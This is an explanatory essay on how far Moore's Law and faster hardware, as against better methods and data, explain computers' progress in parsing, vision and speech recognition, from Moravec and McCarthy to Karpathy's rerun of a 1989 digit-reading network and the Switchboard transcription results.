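# Moore's Law and machine perception: has faster hardware taught computers to parse, understand and see?

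## What do Moore's Law and "understanding" each measure?

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate, which engineers since 1975 have usually given as every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. For decades, computers became faster and cheaper as the doubling continued, and some people who thought about artificial intelligence used it to predict when machines would follow speech, read a page and recognise what stood in front of them. They expected this to happen once a machine could carry out enough calculations per second.

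For most of that time, computers could not dependably understand ordinary sentences or pick out a cup on a table, even as they became many millions of times faster. Then, within about fifteen years, much of that changed. It is hard to say how much of the change came from hardware while both "Moore's Law" and "understanding" are vague. Moore's Law at least has a unit, components per chip, but "understanding" has none, so anyone who wants to measure it has to pick a test to stand in for it.

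### Four trends under one name

Moore (1965) was writing about cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the price of the silicon and its package over more parts, so each part gets cheaper. Past a certain number, defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number of components per chip at 50 in 1965, expected about 1,000 by 1970, and noted that it had roughly doubled every year. Ten more years at that pace would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He based this trend on just five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the prediction.

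The largest chips kept to the trend, and in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the sources of the growth. Since 1959 chips had become about 20 times larger, and finer lines had packed about 32 times more into the same area. Together these explained a factor of 640 out of a total increase of some 65,000 times. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design, meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface, and he thought this could yield at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The figure of 18 months appears in neither paper, although IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* gives it as the doubling time at which growth later settled.

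The engineer Carver Mead called the trend a law, and chip makers then worked to keep up with it, so it partly reflects their own targets. *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (Hennessy and Patterson, 2019) reports that growth in component counts began to slow around 2000, and that by 2018 counts were roughly one-fifteenth of what Moore's 1975 rate predicted.

People also say "Moore's Law" when they mean one of three other quantities:

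- Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. It largely sets how fast a single chain of instructions runs, and older writing on AI often gives the result in MIPS, millions of instructions per second.
- Price-performance is how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys. It can slow while chips still improve: Grace (2017) tentatively found that a tenfold fall in the price of computing, once a matter of about four years, was taking more like twelve.
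- The total computing used on a job depends on budgets as well as on chips. Asterisk, a magazine, gives it as a product: running time, times the number of processors, times the top speed of each, times the share of the time they are actually busy.

The last of these can grow with no progress in hardware. A company that buys ten times as many chips and runs them twice as long does twenty times as much computing, if it keeps them equally busy.

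### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Moore noted in his 1965 article that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit of area. Robert Dennard later turned this into a rule that engineers call Dennard scaling. If every dimension of a transistor (the tiny switch from which chips are built) shrinks to 70 per cent, the transistor takes up half the area. If its voltage is lowered by the same proportion, it can switch about 40 per cent faster while drawing half the power. A chip of the same size can then hold twice as many transistors without giving off more heat.

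Most of that saving comes from the voltage. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt), the square of the voltage, and the number of switches per second. Under Dennard's rule, these change by factors of 0.7, 0.49 and 1.43, which multiply to about a half. If the voltage stays fixed, the product is 1. Each transistor then uses as much power as its larger predecessor, but twice as many fit in the same space, so the heat per unit of area doubles.

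Chip makers ran into roughly this problem. Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) names two limits. Engineers had difficulty getting below one volt, and the insulating layer inside the transistor leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick. The post says Dennard scaling halted in 2007, while Hennessy and Patterson say it began slowing that year and was almost gone by 2012. Intel's clock speeds flattened earlier, around the start of 2003, according to Sutter's essay for programmers, *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004). He calculated that on the earlier trend Intel should have been selling 10 GHz chips by early 2005, but it had reached only 3.4 GHz and had just abandoned its plans for 4 GHz.

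The number of transistors kept rising, so manufacturers used them to put several processors on one chip. Sutter warned that two 3 GHz processors do not equal one at 6 GHz, because the two have to coordinate and because most programs of the time were a single sequence of steps that only one processor could execute. Under Amdahl's Law, if a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the whole program more than ten times faster. With only 1 per cent in sequence, 64 processors yield a speedup of about 35 by Hennessy and Patterson's figures (the formula alone gives 39). In their series for general-purpose processors, performance grew by about 50 per cent a year between 1986 and 2002, but by only about 3 per cent a year by the end of the series.

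Some computations have hardly any steps that must run in sequence, and these kept getting faster. Graphics chips apply one instruction to many numbers at once, because a screen has many dots that all need the same processing. Neural networks can be computed the same way. Their arithmetic consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers and tolerates low precision, so a chip can give more of its area to arithmetic and less to control. Hennessy and Patterson report that Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in service since 2015 for running trained networks, was 29 times faster than a general-purpose processor on a mix of six typical jobs and used less than half the power.

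Software matters as much as hardware here. The same two authors describe an experiment in which programmers took a short Python program that multiplies two grids of numbers and rewrote it to use all of the processor's capabilities. Python is convenient but slow, and the new version ran about 62,000 times faster on the same kind of machine. They concede that the gap is usually smaller, but suggest that many programs could run 100 to 1,000 times faster, which equals about seven to ten doublings in speed without a new chip.

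### Parsing, comprehension and perception

Parsing means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "The dog that chased the cat was tired", a correct parse attaches "was tired" to "the dog", although "the cat" is closer.

Comprehension means working out what a text implies about the world as well as what it states. Anyone who comprehends "Ben left the ice cream in the car and spent the afternoon at the beach" can infer that Ben came back to melted ice cream, even though the sentence doesn't mention melting.

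Machine perception means turning sound, images or other sensor data into a usable description of what is there. A phone does this when it photographs a kitchen table and reports that a cup is to the left of a plate.

A computer can have one of these abilities without the others. A parser can mark the subject, verb and object of "The wug blicked the dax" even though the words stand for nothing. A roadside camera can read number plates without using grammar. A chatbot that accepts only text may answer the question about Ben correctly but be unable to find a cup in a photo. Success at one task is therefore weak evidence of success at the others, and the date when computers learned to "understand" depends on which task is meant. Comprehension tests also score only a system's answers, so they can't settle the disagreement among philosophers about whether anything inside the system counts as understanding.

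### How developers train a network and test it

For a long time, programmers tried to write rules for such tasks by hand. Most current systems are based on neural networks, for which nobody writes the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes these networks as layers of simple, connected units. Researchers call the units neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells, and call the strength of each connection a weight.

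Suppose the network has to learn to recognise cups from labelled photos, without being given a definition of a cup. Each photo goes in as a list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of each dot. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on its connections, adds up the results and passes a number on to the next layer. The last layer's output might be 70 per cent bowl and 20 per cent cup. The training program compares this with the right answer, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts each one a little in that direction. It then repeats the process with many other photos. By the end, the early layers typically respond to edges and simple shapes, and the later ones to combinations such as faces or whole objects.

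Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Researchers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. It rises with the number of weights and the number of examples. People have to supply the right answers for photos, but not for text, because the network can guess the next word and the text already contains the answer. A network trained this way is a language model, and it can then answer questions and follow instructions. If it also takes images, it is a vision-language model.

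To find out what a system can do, researchers mostly use a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with known answers. A score of 90 per cent means little on its own, so they often add a human baseline, the score that people obtain on the same items. That baseline depends on who the people are and how they work, and hurried volunteers score very differently from rested specialists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers who cite a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and under what conditions they worked. The same questions apply to any claim that a machine sees or reads "at human level".

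Reliability is a separate measure of how often a system succeeds on ordinary, varied inputs. If its errors are independent, a system that gets 95 per cent of items right will complete a twenty-item job without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. The items people encounter in practice also differ from those on the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", because the same system may excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at a basic task. It also warns that test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness.

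### What a thousandfold speedup buys

The doubling time of transistor density "is no guide to technical progress generally", according to the column in IEEE Spectrum, which cites American maize yields, up by 2 per cent a year since 1950. Parsing and vision depend on chips more directly than maize does, so the comparison is a little weak. For these two tasks, the useful question is how the amount of computation grows with the size of the problem.

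At one doubling every two years, computers become 1,024 times faster in twenty years. How much this helps a program that could just handle 20 items in the time available depends on how its work grows with the length of the input. If the work grows in proportion to length, as it does when a program looks up each word of a text in a dictionary, the faster computer can handle an input 1,024 times longer. If the work grows with the cube of the length, as it does when a program examines every group of three items, the input can be only about 10 times longer, because 10 × 10 × 10 is roughly 1,024. If each added item multiplies the work by four, as it does when a planner tries all four options at every step, the program can handle 25 items instead of 20, because 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 is exactly 1,024.

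| Speedup | Years at one doubling per two years | Work grows in proportion to length | Work grows with the cube of length | Each item multiplies work by four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 20 items | 20 items | 20 items |
| 32-fold | 10 | 640 | 63 | 22 |
| 1,024-fold | 20 | 20,480 | 201 | 25 |
| about a million-fold | 40 | about 21 million | about 2,030 | 30 |

In the last column, forty years of doubling take the program from 20 items to 30. A better method can do far more. If the work grew only with the cube of the number of items, solving the same problem for 20 items would take 8,000 steps instead of about 1.1 trillion. That equals 27 doublings of speed, or 54 years of Moore's Law. Researchers use the term algorithmic progress for getting the same result with less computation or less data.

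All this assumes that somebody already has a program that would give the right answer if it ran long enough. Without such a program for recognising a cup, a faster computer still gets the wrong answer. A forecaster therefore can't predict when an ability will arrive from the hardware trend alone, but must also know how the computation a task requires grows and whether any method for the task exists. Neural networks complicate that last condition because training uses computation to find the method.

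## Were early researchers short of computing power or of ideas?

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, believed that researchers lacked a method. He wrote in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007) that the computers of thirty years earlier had been "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". In the late 1970s his Stanford laboratory used computers that carried out about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS).

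McCarthy argued that a program can do only what its designers understand well enough to write down. He thought computers already had plenty of speed and memory, so if one needed an enormous amount of calculation to match a person, its designers had failed to work out how the person did it. He used chess as an example. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, which McCarthy saw as a substitute for understanding. People divide a position into parts and analyse each one, and he expected that programs with better methods would play at human level with far less computing. He blamed the poor play of Go programs on the same lack of understanding. Go programs caught up in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol, but AlphaGo relied on trained neural networks and on far more hardware than Deep Blue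 had.

McCarthy took a similar view of language. He thought a computer needed to understand the subject of a text as well as parse its sentences, and in 2007 programmers could supply that understanding only for very narrow subjects. He added that programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Language models later learned in the reverse order, acquiring most of their ability with language by predicting text.

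His claim about old computers is hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on ignorance. It also leaves out how researchers would find the right program. A program that understands English might fit on a 1977 computer, but researchers might still need a much faster one to discover it, since they learn what works largely by trying things.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that researchers could try very little on the machines they had. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) wrote that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed close to 1 MIPS.

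Moravec explained this by the history of laboratory budgets. In the late 1950s the few AI centres had some of the largest computers in existence, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of a MIPS and cost about as much as a supercomputer did in 1998. Early programs for reasoning and translation disappointed their sponsors, and budgets shrank. Laboratories then used progress in hardware to buy cheaper computers instead of faster ones. In the 1960s they had machines that cost a few million dollars, and for most of the 1970s they used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. A Vax in the early 1980s cost $100,000 and a Sun-3 workstation a few years later about $10,000, and both ran at about 1 MIPS. By 1990 that speed cost $1,000, and there was no reason to buy anything slower. The power available to each program then roughly doubled every year, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.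 Moravec pointed out that machines began to read print, recognise speech and drive across the country in those same years.

To show why speed mattered so much for perception, he listed what vision programs had managed at different speeds while keeping up with a live camera:

| Computer speed | What a vision program can do | Moravec's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or white spot on a mottled background | Thirty years of vision research |
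| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long trips by Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 MIPS | Build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Programs that compare two camera views, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that pick parts out of a bin |

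Finding a cup on a crowded table belongs in the bottom row. No robot had 10,000 MIPS in 1998, and Moravec got that figure from programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS. An hour at 10 MIPS is 36 billion instructions, which would take a 1-MIPS computer ten hours. A researcher in 1975 with such a program and enough memory to hold it could have started it in the evening and had the object's location by morning. That would have been useless for steering a robot, but it would have proved that the method worked. So hardware speed can't fully explain why nobody had the method. It does help explain why developing one took so long, because a programmer who gets one result per night can test only a few hundred ideas a year. Moravec wrote that his evidence ended at this level because research careers were too short and computer memories too small.

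Moravec's history is easiest to test on chess, which he named as the visible exception to the freeze. From 1960 onwards, a series of computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. The first full chess program, in 1958, played very badly. By 1997, Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer. Moravec attributed the improvement to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring and, above all, a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore.

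This supports him only up to a point. Chess programmers knew almost from the start how to use more speed. Their programs listed the legal moves and scored the resulting positions, and a faster computer could look further ahead. People who wanted a computer to recognise a cup had no equivalent procedure, so a supercomputer might not have helped them much in 1970.

Some AI groups also escaped the freeze before 1990. In 1983 the US defence research agency DARPA started Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme that aimed at machine vision, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, and paid for parallel computers to run them. These included the Connection Machine, which had up to 65,536 simple processors, and Carnegie Mellon's Warp, which could do about 100 million arithmetic operations a second and helped Navlab to follow roads. Warp fits the 100-MIPS row of Moravec's table well, but it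 also means that some researchers in the 1980s had far more than the typical 1 MIPS. The programme did not produce general machine vision, which is some evidence for McCarthy's side, although researchers had these computers for only a few years and found them awkward to program.

Progress in the 1990s is harder to attribute to faster hardware because other things changed too. Moravec's best example from speech is Sphinx II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It had a vocabulary of several thousand words and could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker, running on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It also used statistical tables that a learning program had fitted to hundreds of hours of recordings from thousands of volunteers, and faster chips could not have supplied those recordings.

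Moravec thought speed came first. At 1 MIPS, he wrote, the best programs were small and carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh many hypotheses using many adjustable numbers, and a learning procedure set those numbers better than an overburdened programmer. Character-reading software followed this pattern. The good programs of the late 1980s, running at 10 MIPS, used hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. This plausibly explains why learning caught on when it did, but the speed, the data and the statistics all arrived within a few years of each other, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed.

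### Does software keep up?

Moravec assumed that people would find good uses for faster machines. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, complained in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) that programmers didn't seem to write much better software as computers became much faster, which he found embarrassing. He described a "reverse Moore's Law", under which programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up whatever the hardware offers.

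His example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop so that he could search their contents. Around 1990 it took about an hour. By 2000 he had a laptop that was faster and roomier in every way, and he had to leave the indexing to run overnight. Lanier gave several reasons:

- Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work.
- Disks had grown faster than the connections that carry data off them, so the processor had to wait.
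- Large programs accumulate old code, and programmers spend more and more effort on making the pieces fit together.

He saw no evidence that Moore's Law could outrun all this without new intellectual achievements that nobody had foreseen.

The example is weaker than it looks. Lanier assumed that computing speed doubles every year and a half, which would make the newer processor about 100 times faster. If "overnight" means ten hours and the processor was busy throughout, it did 1,000 times as much work as the old one. The wait was longer mostly because he had many more files and the connection to the disk was slow. The same files would presumably have taken much less time than before. Lanier also conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved, and these are much closer to understanding than a file index is.

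Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech recognition, replied the following year in *One Half of an Argument* (Kurzweil, 2001). He agreed that sufficient hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, but argued that software was improving too. In 1985, he wrote, a $5,000 speech recognition package had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, was not very accurate, required the speaker to pause between words and took three hours to train. In 2001, a $50 package recognised 100,000 words of continuous speech far more accurately after five minutes of training. He also responded to the point that computers seemed slower to respond than they used to, suggesting that Lanier try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old one.

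Kurzweil's prices show that buyers got much more for their money, but not how much of the gain came from software, because the 2001 package ran on far faster computers and the number of buyers also affects the price. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubles about every six years, compared with one year for the price-performance of processors. Over thirty years, those rates give a 32-fold gain in productivity and a billionfold gain in hardware, which is close to what Lanier was complaining about. Kurzweil based the productivity estimate on his experience with his own small teams. It measures how much programmers produce rather than how much computation their programs need to get the right answer, which neither man measured.

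Kurzweil had a better reply to the complaint that large programs are brittle. He pointed out that for pattern recognition he and his colleagues mostly used self-organising methods such as neural networks, which can become more complex without anyone writing more rules. These methods proved important for perception and language. He relied even more on a plan to copy the methods of the human brain, and expected detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. Most current systems owe little to that plan.

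### The complexity brake

Kurzweil had predicted a "singularity", the point at which artificial intelligence overtakes human intelligence, by 2045. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied in MIT Technology Review that faster hardware would not be enough and that the software would not be ready.

The research group AI Impacts summarized Allen and Greaves's reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015). Developers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought it unlikely that anyone would manage the first by 2045, because brain science advances irregularly and runs into what they called a complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists understand, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. They thought duplicating a brain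 would fail too, because even a good scan is useless to someone who doesn't know how the parts behave. They expected the same brake to slow AI research, which in their view was far from the goal and not speeding up exponentially.

AI Impacts objected that the argument rests on impressions. Saying that progress is slow and has far to go does not show that it will miss a particular date, unless someone measures both the speed and the distance. The group also noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed.

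Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had answered none of the arguments in his book, *The Singularity Is Near*. He had already given one reply to the complexity brake in his exchange with Lanier. He calculated that the human genome, with its repetitions removed, holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. Describing a brain's wiring takes about a million times more. He concluded that the brain's design must be fairly simple, and that most of its complexity must develop as it grows and encounters the world.

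The calculation makes it more believable that a compact recipe for intelligence exists, but it doesn't show how hard the recipe is to find. McCarthy's claim about old computers has the same gap. Events since 2011 have weakened the case for the complexity brake, at least for language and vision. Researchers made rapid progress on both by training larger networks on more data, without first understanding how people read or see. Allen and Greaves had treated that understanding as the bottleneck, and for these abilities it mostly wasn't. Their conclusion about 2045 remains open.

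### Rerunning a 1989 network

These arguments all depend on how people interpret the history. A more direct way to separate the effects of hardware and ideas is to take an old system and change one of them at a time.

Designers of neural networks have depended on hardware from the beginning. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, a talk to chip engineers, called the history of these networks "inextricable from hardware". In the perceptron, an early network, each weight was an adjustable resistor that a motor turned. By 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues could do everything in software, and they trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 weights, and training it on 7,291 greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels took three days on a Sun workstation.

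In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt this network as closely as he could and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times faster than the original. That is well short of the 90,000-fold gain expected from doubling every two years for 33 years. The network is tiny and its weights change after every image, so little of the work can be split between processors, and an expensive graphics chip was slower than the laptop. Karpathy guessed that he could make training another 100 times faster by processing all the images together.

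He then changed other things to reduce the errors. The original images no longer exist, so he used similar ones from a later collection, which may partly explain why his baseline differs from the published result.

| Version of the network | Errors on test images |
|---|---|
| LeCun and colleagues, as published in 1989 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's rerun with the 1989 method | 4.09% |
| Same images, modern methods | 1.59% |
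| Seven times as many images, 1989 method | 2.74% |
| Seven times as many images, modern methods | 1.25% |

Modern methods alone removed about 60 per cent of the errors when Karpathy added them one after another. A newer way of scoring the network's answers eliminated its mistakes on the training images but raised the test error slightly, to 4.38 per cent. A newer rule for adjusting the weights cut the test error to 3.59 per cent. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, to give the network more varied examples, cut it to 2.19 per cent. The final drop to 1.59 per cent came mostly from dropout, which switches off some neurons at random during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

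More data alone removed about a third of the errors. Karpathy did not test a larger network, but he argued that further gains would probably need one, and that if he had travelled back to 1989 he would eventually have been stuck without a bigger computer.

The improvements also needed more computing time. Training with all the modern methods took nearly four times as long, which would have been almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation. The run with the old method and more images showed the network about 30 times as many examples in total, which would have taken roughly three months on the same machine.

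Even so, a researcher in 1989 who knew exactly what to try could have tested Karpathy's four changes in sequence in about 24 days, so for this small task ideas were the tighter limit. But nobody in 1989 knew what to try. Karpathy could choose from techniques that thousands of people had developed over three decades, and he could drop a failed experiment after a few minutes. He tried several others that didn't help, and each of those could have taken days at 1989 speeds. Dropout appeared only in 2012, when researchers were training far larger networks on graphics chips.

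Chess gives a similar result in the opposite test, running a new program on old hardware. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, Stockfish, a leading modern chess program, could match Deep Blue on a 486 personal computer from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives Stockfish 8 a rating of about 3,400 under tournament conditions, and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 home computer. Kasparov's rating at the time was a little over 2,800. Better methods therefore improved computer chess about as much as ten years of hardware progress. But Stockfish's developers choose between versions of the program by running enormous numbers of test games on volunteers' computers, which nobody could have done in 1994. Chess programs based on neural networks also lose more of their strength on slow machines.

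### Language models on old computers

Hobbyists have done the same with language. The programmer Kheng Meng Yeo (2025) adapted a short program by Karpathy to run small language models under DOS, the operating system of early personal computers. On a 486 from the early 1990s, a model with 260,000 weights produced about two tokens (words or parts of words) per second. On a laptop from 1996, a model with 15 million weights produced 0.43 tokens per second. These models write simple children's stories because Karpathy trained them only on such stories.

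Yeo's newer computers were faster, but by less than one might expect. A laptop from 2004 ran the smallest model at 332 tokens per second, and one from 2020 ran it at 386. The program runs under DOS, which uses only one of the processor cores on a modern chip.

Larger models soon become impractical. In *Running Llama on Windows 98*, EXO Labs reported that a Windows 98 computer with a Pentium II processor generated 39 tokens per second with the smallest model and about one with a model of 15 million weights. The machine had too little memory to run all of Llama 3.2 1B, which has a billion weights and is still small by current standards, but the company estimated a speed of 0.0093 tokens per second. At that speed, a reply of 100 tokens would take about three hours.

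McCarthy could fairly count the smaller models as support, since they let a computer from the early 1990s write grammatical English with a program that nobody had at the time. But Karpathy trained the models on modern hardware, and Yeo copied the resulting weights onto his machines. Moravec predicted this arrangement in 1998. He expected manufacturers to train programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than a robot's own and then copy the results into the robots.

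The Pentium II could run the model with 15 million weights, but it would have been far too slow to train it. Suppose the model is trained on 500 million tokens, and that training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. At the speed EXO Labs measured, a single pass through the text would take about 46 years. A researcher could not have tried one design this way, let alone compared several.

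One hobbyist has trained a network on hardware of the age McCarthy had in mind. The program, *ATTN/11*, runs on the PDP-11, a 1970s minicomputer, and trains a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Training takes 350 steps and five and a half minutes, and Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that the network reaches 100 per cent accuracy within 32 kilobytes of memory. The developer cut the training time from hours or days to minutes by replacing slow calculations with tables of precomputed results and tuning the learning rates by hand. A veteran Windows programmer later ran the same code on another PDP-11 and, according to Tom's Hardware, took it as proof that the essence of these systems fits on a very old machine.

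The network learns only one simple rule for handling short sequences, though, and cannot process English. An engineer in 1976 could have built it if given the design, which researchers published in 2017, but would have had little reason to, because a few lines of ordinary code can apply such a rule without any training. Karpathy similarly noticed in his own experiment that several of the most important recent inventions help only when the network is much larger than any LeCun could have trained in 1989.

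## Has faster hardware made speech recognition and parsing reliable?

Speech recognition and parsing both recover the form of language. A recogniser turns sound into words, and a parser turns words into the structure of a sentence. Both have to search an enormous number of candidates, which a faster computer can do more quickly. But programmers already had efficient search methods for both by the 1970s, and they found it much harder to score the candidates so that the right one ranked first.

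### How a recogniser finds the words

Speech has no gaps between words, although people hear them as separate. *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, a review from the 1990s, gives the example of "grey whales", in which the two words run together and the vowel they share sounds different in each because of the sounds around it. Different voices, microphones and background noise add more variation.

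Recognisers of that period typically worked in four steps:

1. Every hundredth of a second, the program measures the frequencies in about 20 milliseconds of sound and replaces them with the closest of 256 stored patterns.
2. For each basic speech sound it has a small model with three states, roughly the beginning, middle and end of the sound. Each state has a probability for each of the 256 patterns, and further probabilities for staying in that state or moving to the next.
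3. The program strings these models together into words and sentences. By multiplying the probabilities along a route through the states, it calculates how well a sequence of words fits the recording.
4. It multiplies the result by an estimate of how likely the words are as English, usually from counts of which words follow which in a large body of text. "Grey whales" and "grey wails" sound alike to most speakers, so only this step can separate them.

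Engineers call the models in step 2 hidden Markov models. The states are "hidden" because the recording contains only the sound patterns, and the program has to infer which states produced them.

Ten words chosen from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10<sup>30</sup> sequences, far too many to score one by one. The Viterbi algorithm, published in the 1960s, avoids this by keeping only the best-scoring route into each state after each hundredth of a second of the recording. It can discard the other routes into that state because nothing later in the recording can make them score higher than the best one. The work then grows in proportion to the number of states and the length of the recording. Beam search saves more time by dropping every route whose score falls too far below the best, at the risk of dropping the right one.

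### Harpy met its target on slow computers

In 1971, scientists advising ARPA (now DARPA) set a five-year target for speech understanding. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a system had to accept continuous speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, and misinterpret fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. It could use about 300 million instructions per second of speech, which assumed a 100-MIPS computer taking a few times longer than the speech itself. The budget was $15 million, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

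Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon built several systems. Hearsay-I, from 1972, got 45 per cent of words wrong over a wide range of tasks. Dragon, from 1974, used a Markov model and searched every route, which made it more accurate but five to ten times slower. Harpy, from 1976, kept Dragon's single network of permitted sentences and pronunciations but followed only the most promising routes through it (beam search). It answered requests for documents with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, getting 3 per cent of words wrong and misinterpreting 5 per cent of requests. The steering committee's summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), gives a sentence accuracy of 91 per cent with five speakers.

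Harpy also ran about ten times faster than the target required. It still needed about 30 million instructions per second of speech, so a PDP-10, at just under 1 MIPS, would have taken more than a minute and a half to process a three-second request. If hardware speed doubled every two years, it would take almost seven years to provide the same tenfold saving. Reddy (1980), in *Words into action II*, reported that by 1980 Harpy was running on a low-cost minicomputer and recognising 98 per cent of words.

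Harpy could do this because its task was narrow. Its network contained only the sentences its grammar allowed, and Reddy expected memory to become a problem beyond about 10,000 words. It also relied on sound templates fitted to each speaker. In a test on spoken digits, the word error rate was 2 per cent with those templates and 7 per cent with general ones. Over the telephone it was as high as 11 per cent. A sister system, Hearsay-II, got 16 per cent of sentences wrong with Harpy's simple grammar and 42 per cent with a more complex one.

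Reddy blamed slow progress in speech recognition on the number of ways to build a recogniser. He counted 10 to 15 design decisions with 3 to 10 options each, or between a million and 100 million possible systems. Designers could not judge one choice without building the rest of the system. This supports Moravec's case for speed more than Harpy's running time does, because a faster computer lets a group try more designs.

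### Learning from recordings

The theory of hidden Markov models dates from the late 1960s, but only a few groups used them for speech until ARPA started a new programme in 1984. The models' great advantage was that a program could set their probabilities itself from recordings. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx used them to recognise continuous speech from people it had never been trained on, with a vocabulary of 997 words.

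Sphinx's accuracy depended heavily on its grammar. *The SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and colleagues, 1989) reports that it got 96 per cent of words right when the grammar left it an average of 60 words to choose from at each point. Without a grammar it had to consider all 997 words and got 82 per cent right, so its errors more than quadrupled. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, 1990) gives only 71 per cent without a grammar, apparently for an earlier version. If so, better models of sounds and their neighbours removed over a third of the errors on the same vocabulary.

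By the mid-1990s an ordinary workstation could recognise a few thousand words in real time without special hardware. According to *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition*, error rates had fallen more than fivefold in a decade, and better search and faster computers had together made recognition several orders of magnitude faster.

People still recognised speech far more accurately than machines did. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) compared the best published results for each. On strings of spoken digits, the best machine got 0.72 per cent wrong, while attentive listeners got 0.009 per cent wrong, an 80-fold difference. On letters of the alphabet, the machine got 5 per cent wrong and people got 1.6 per cent wrong, even though the people did a harder version of the task. The gap was wider in noise and in spontaneous conversation.

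Listeners could also identify nonsense syllables with an error rate of only about 1.5 per cent. They had no meaning or grammar to help them, so a lack of understanding can't explain all of the machines' errors. Lippmann recommended research on the sounds themselves, on noise and on spontaneous speech.

### Switchboard and "human parity"

Researchers measured progress on spontaneous speech mainly with Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers about a set topic. The standard score is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. ISIP, a speech research group, reports that six groups took part in the official US tests of autumn 1997 and had error rates of 35 to 43 per cent on a later Switchboard collection. Their error rates were 54 to 58 per cent on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives.

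Neural networks then cut the Switchboard error rate from around 14 per cent in the early 2010s to below 6 per cent in 2016. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported that Microsoft's system slightly outperformed professional transcribers. At IBM, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) checked the human figure in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* and found that people did better than Microsoft had measured, especially on CallHome.

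| Who transcribed | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

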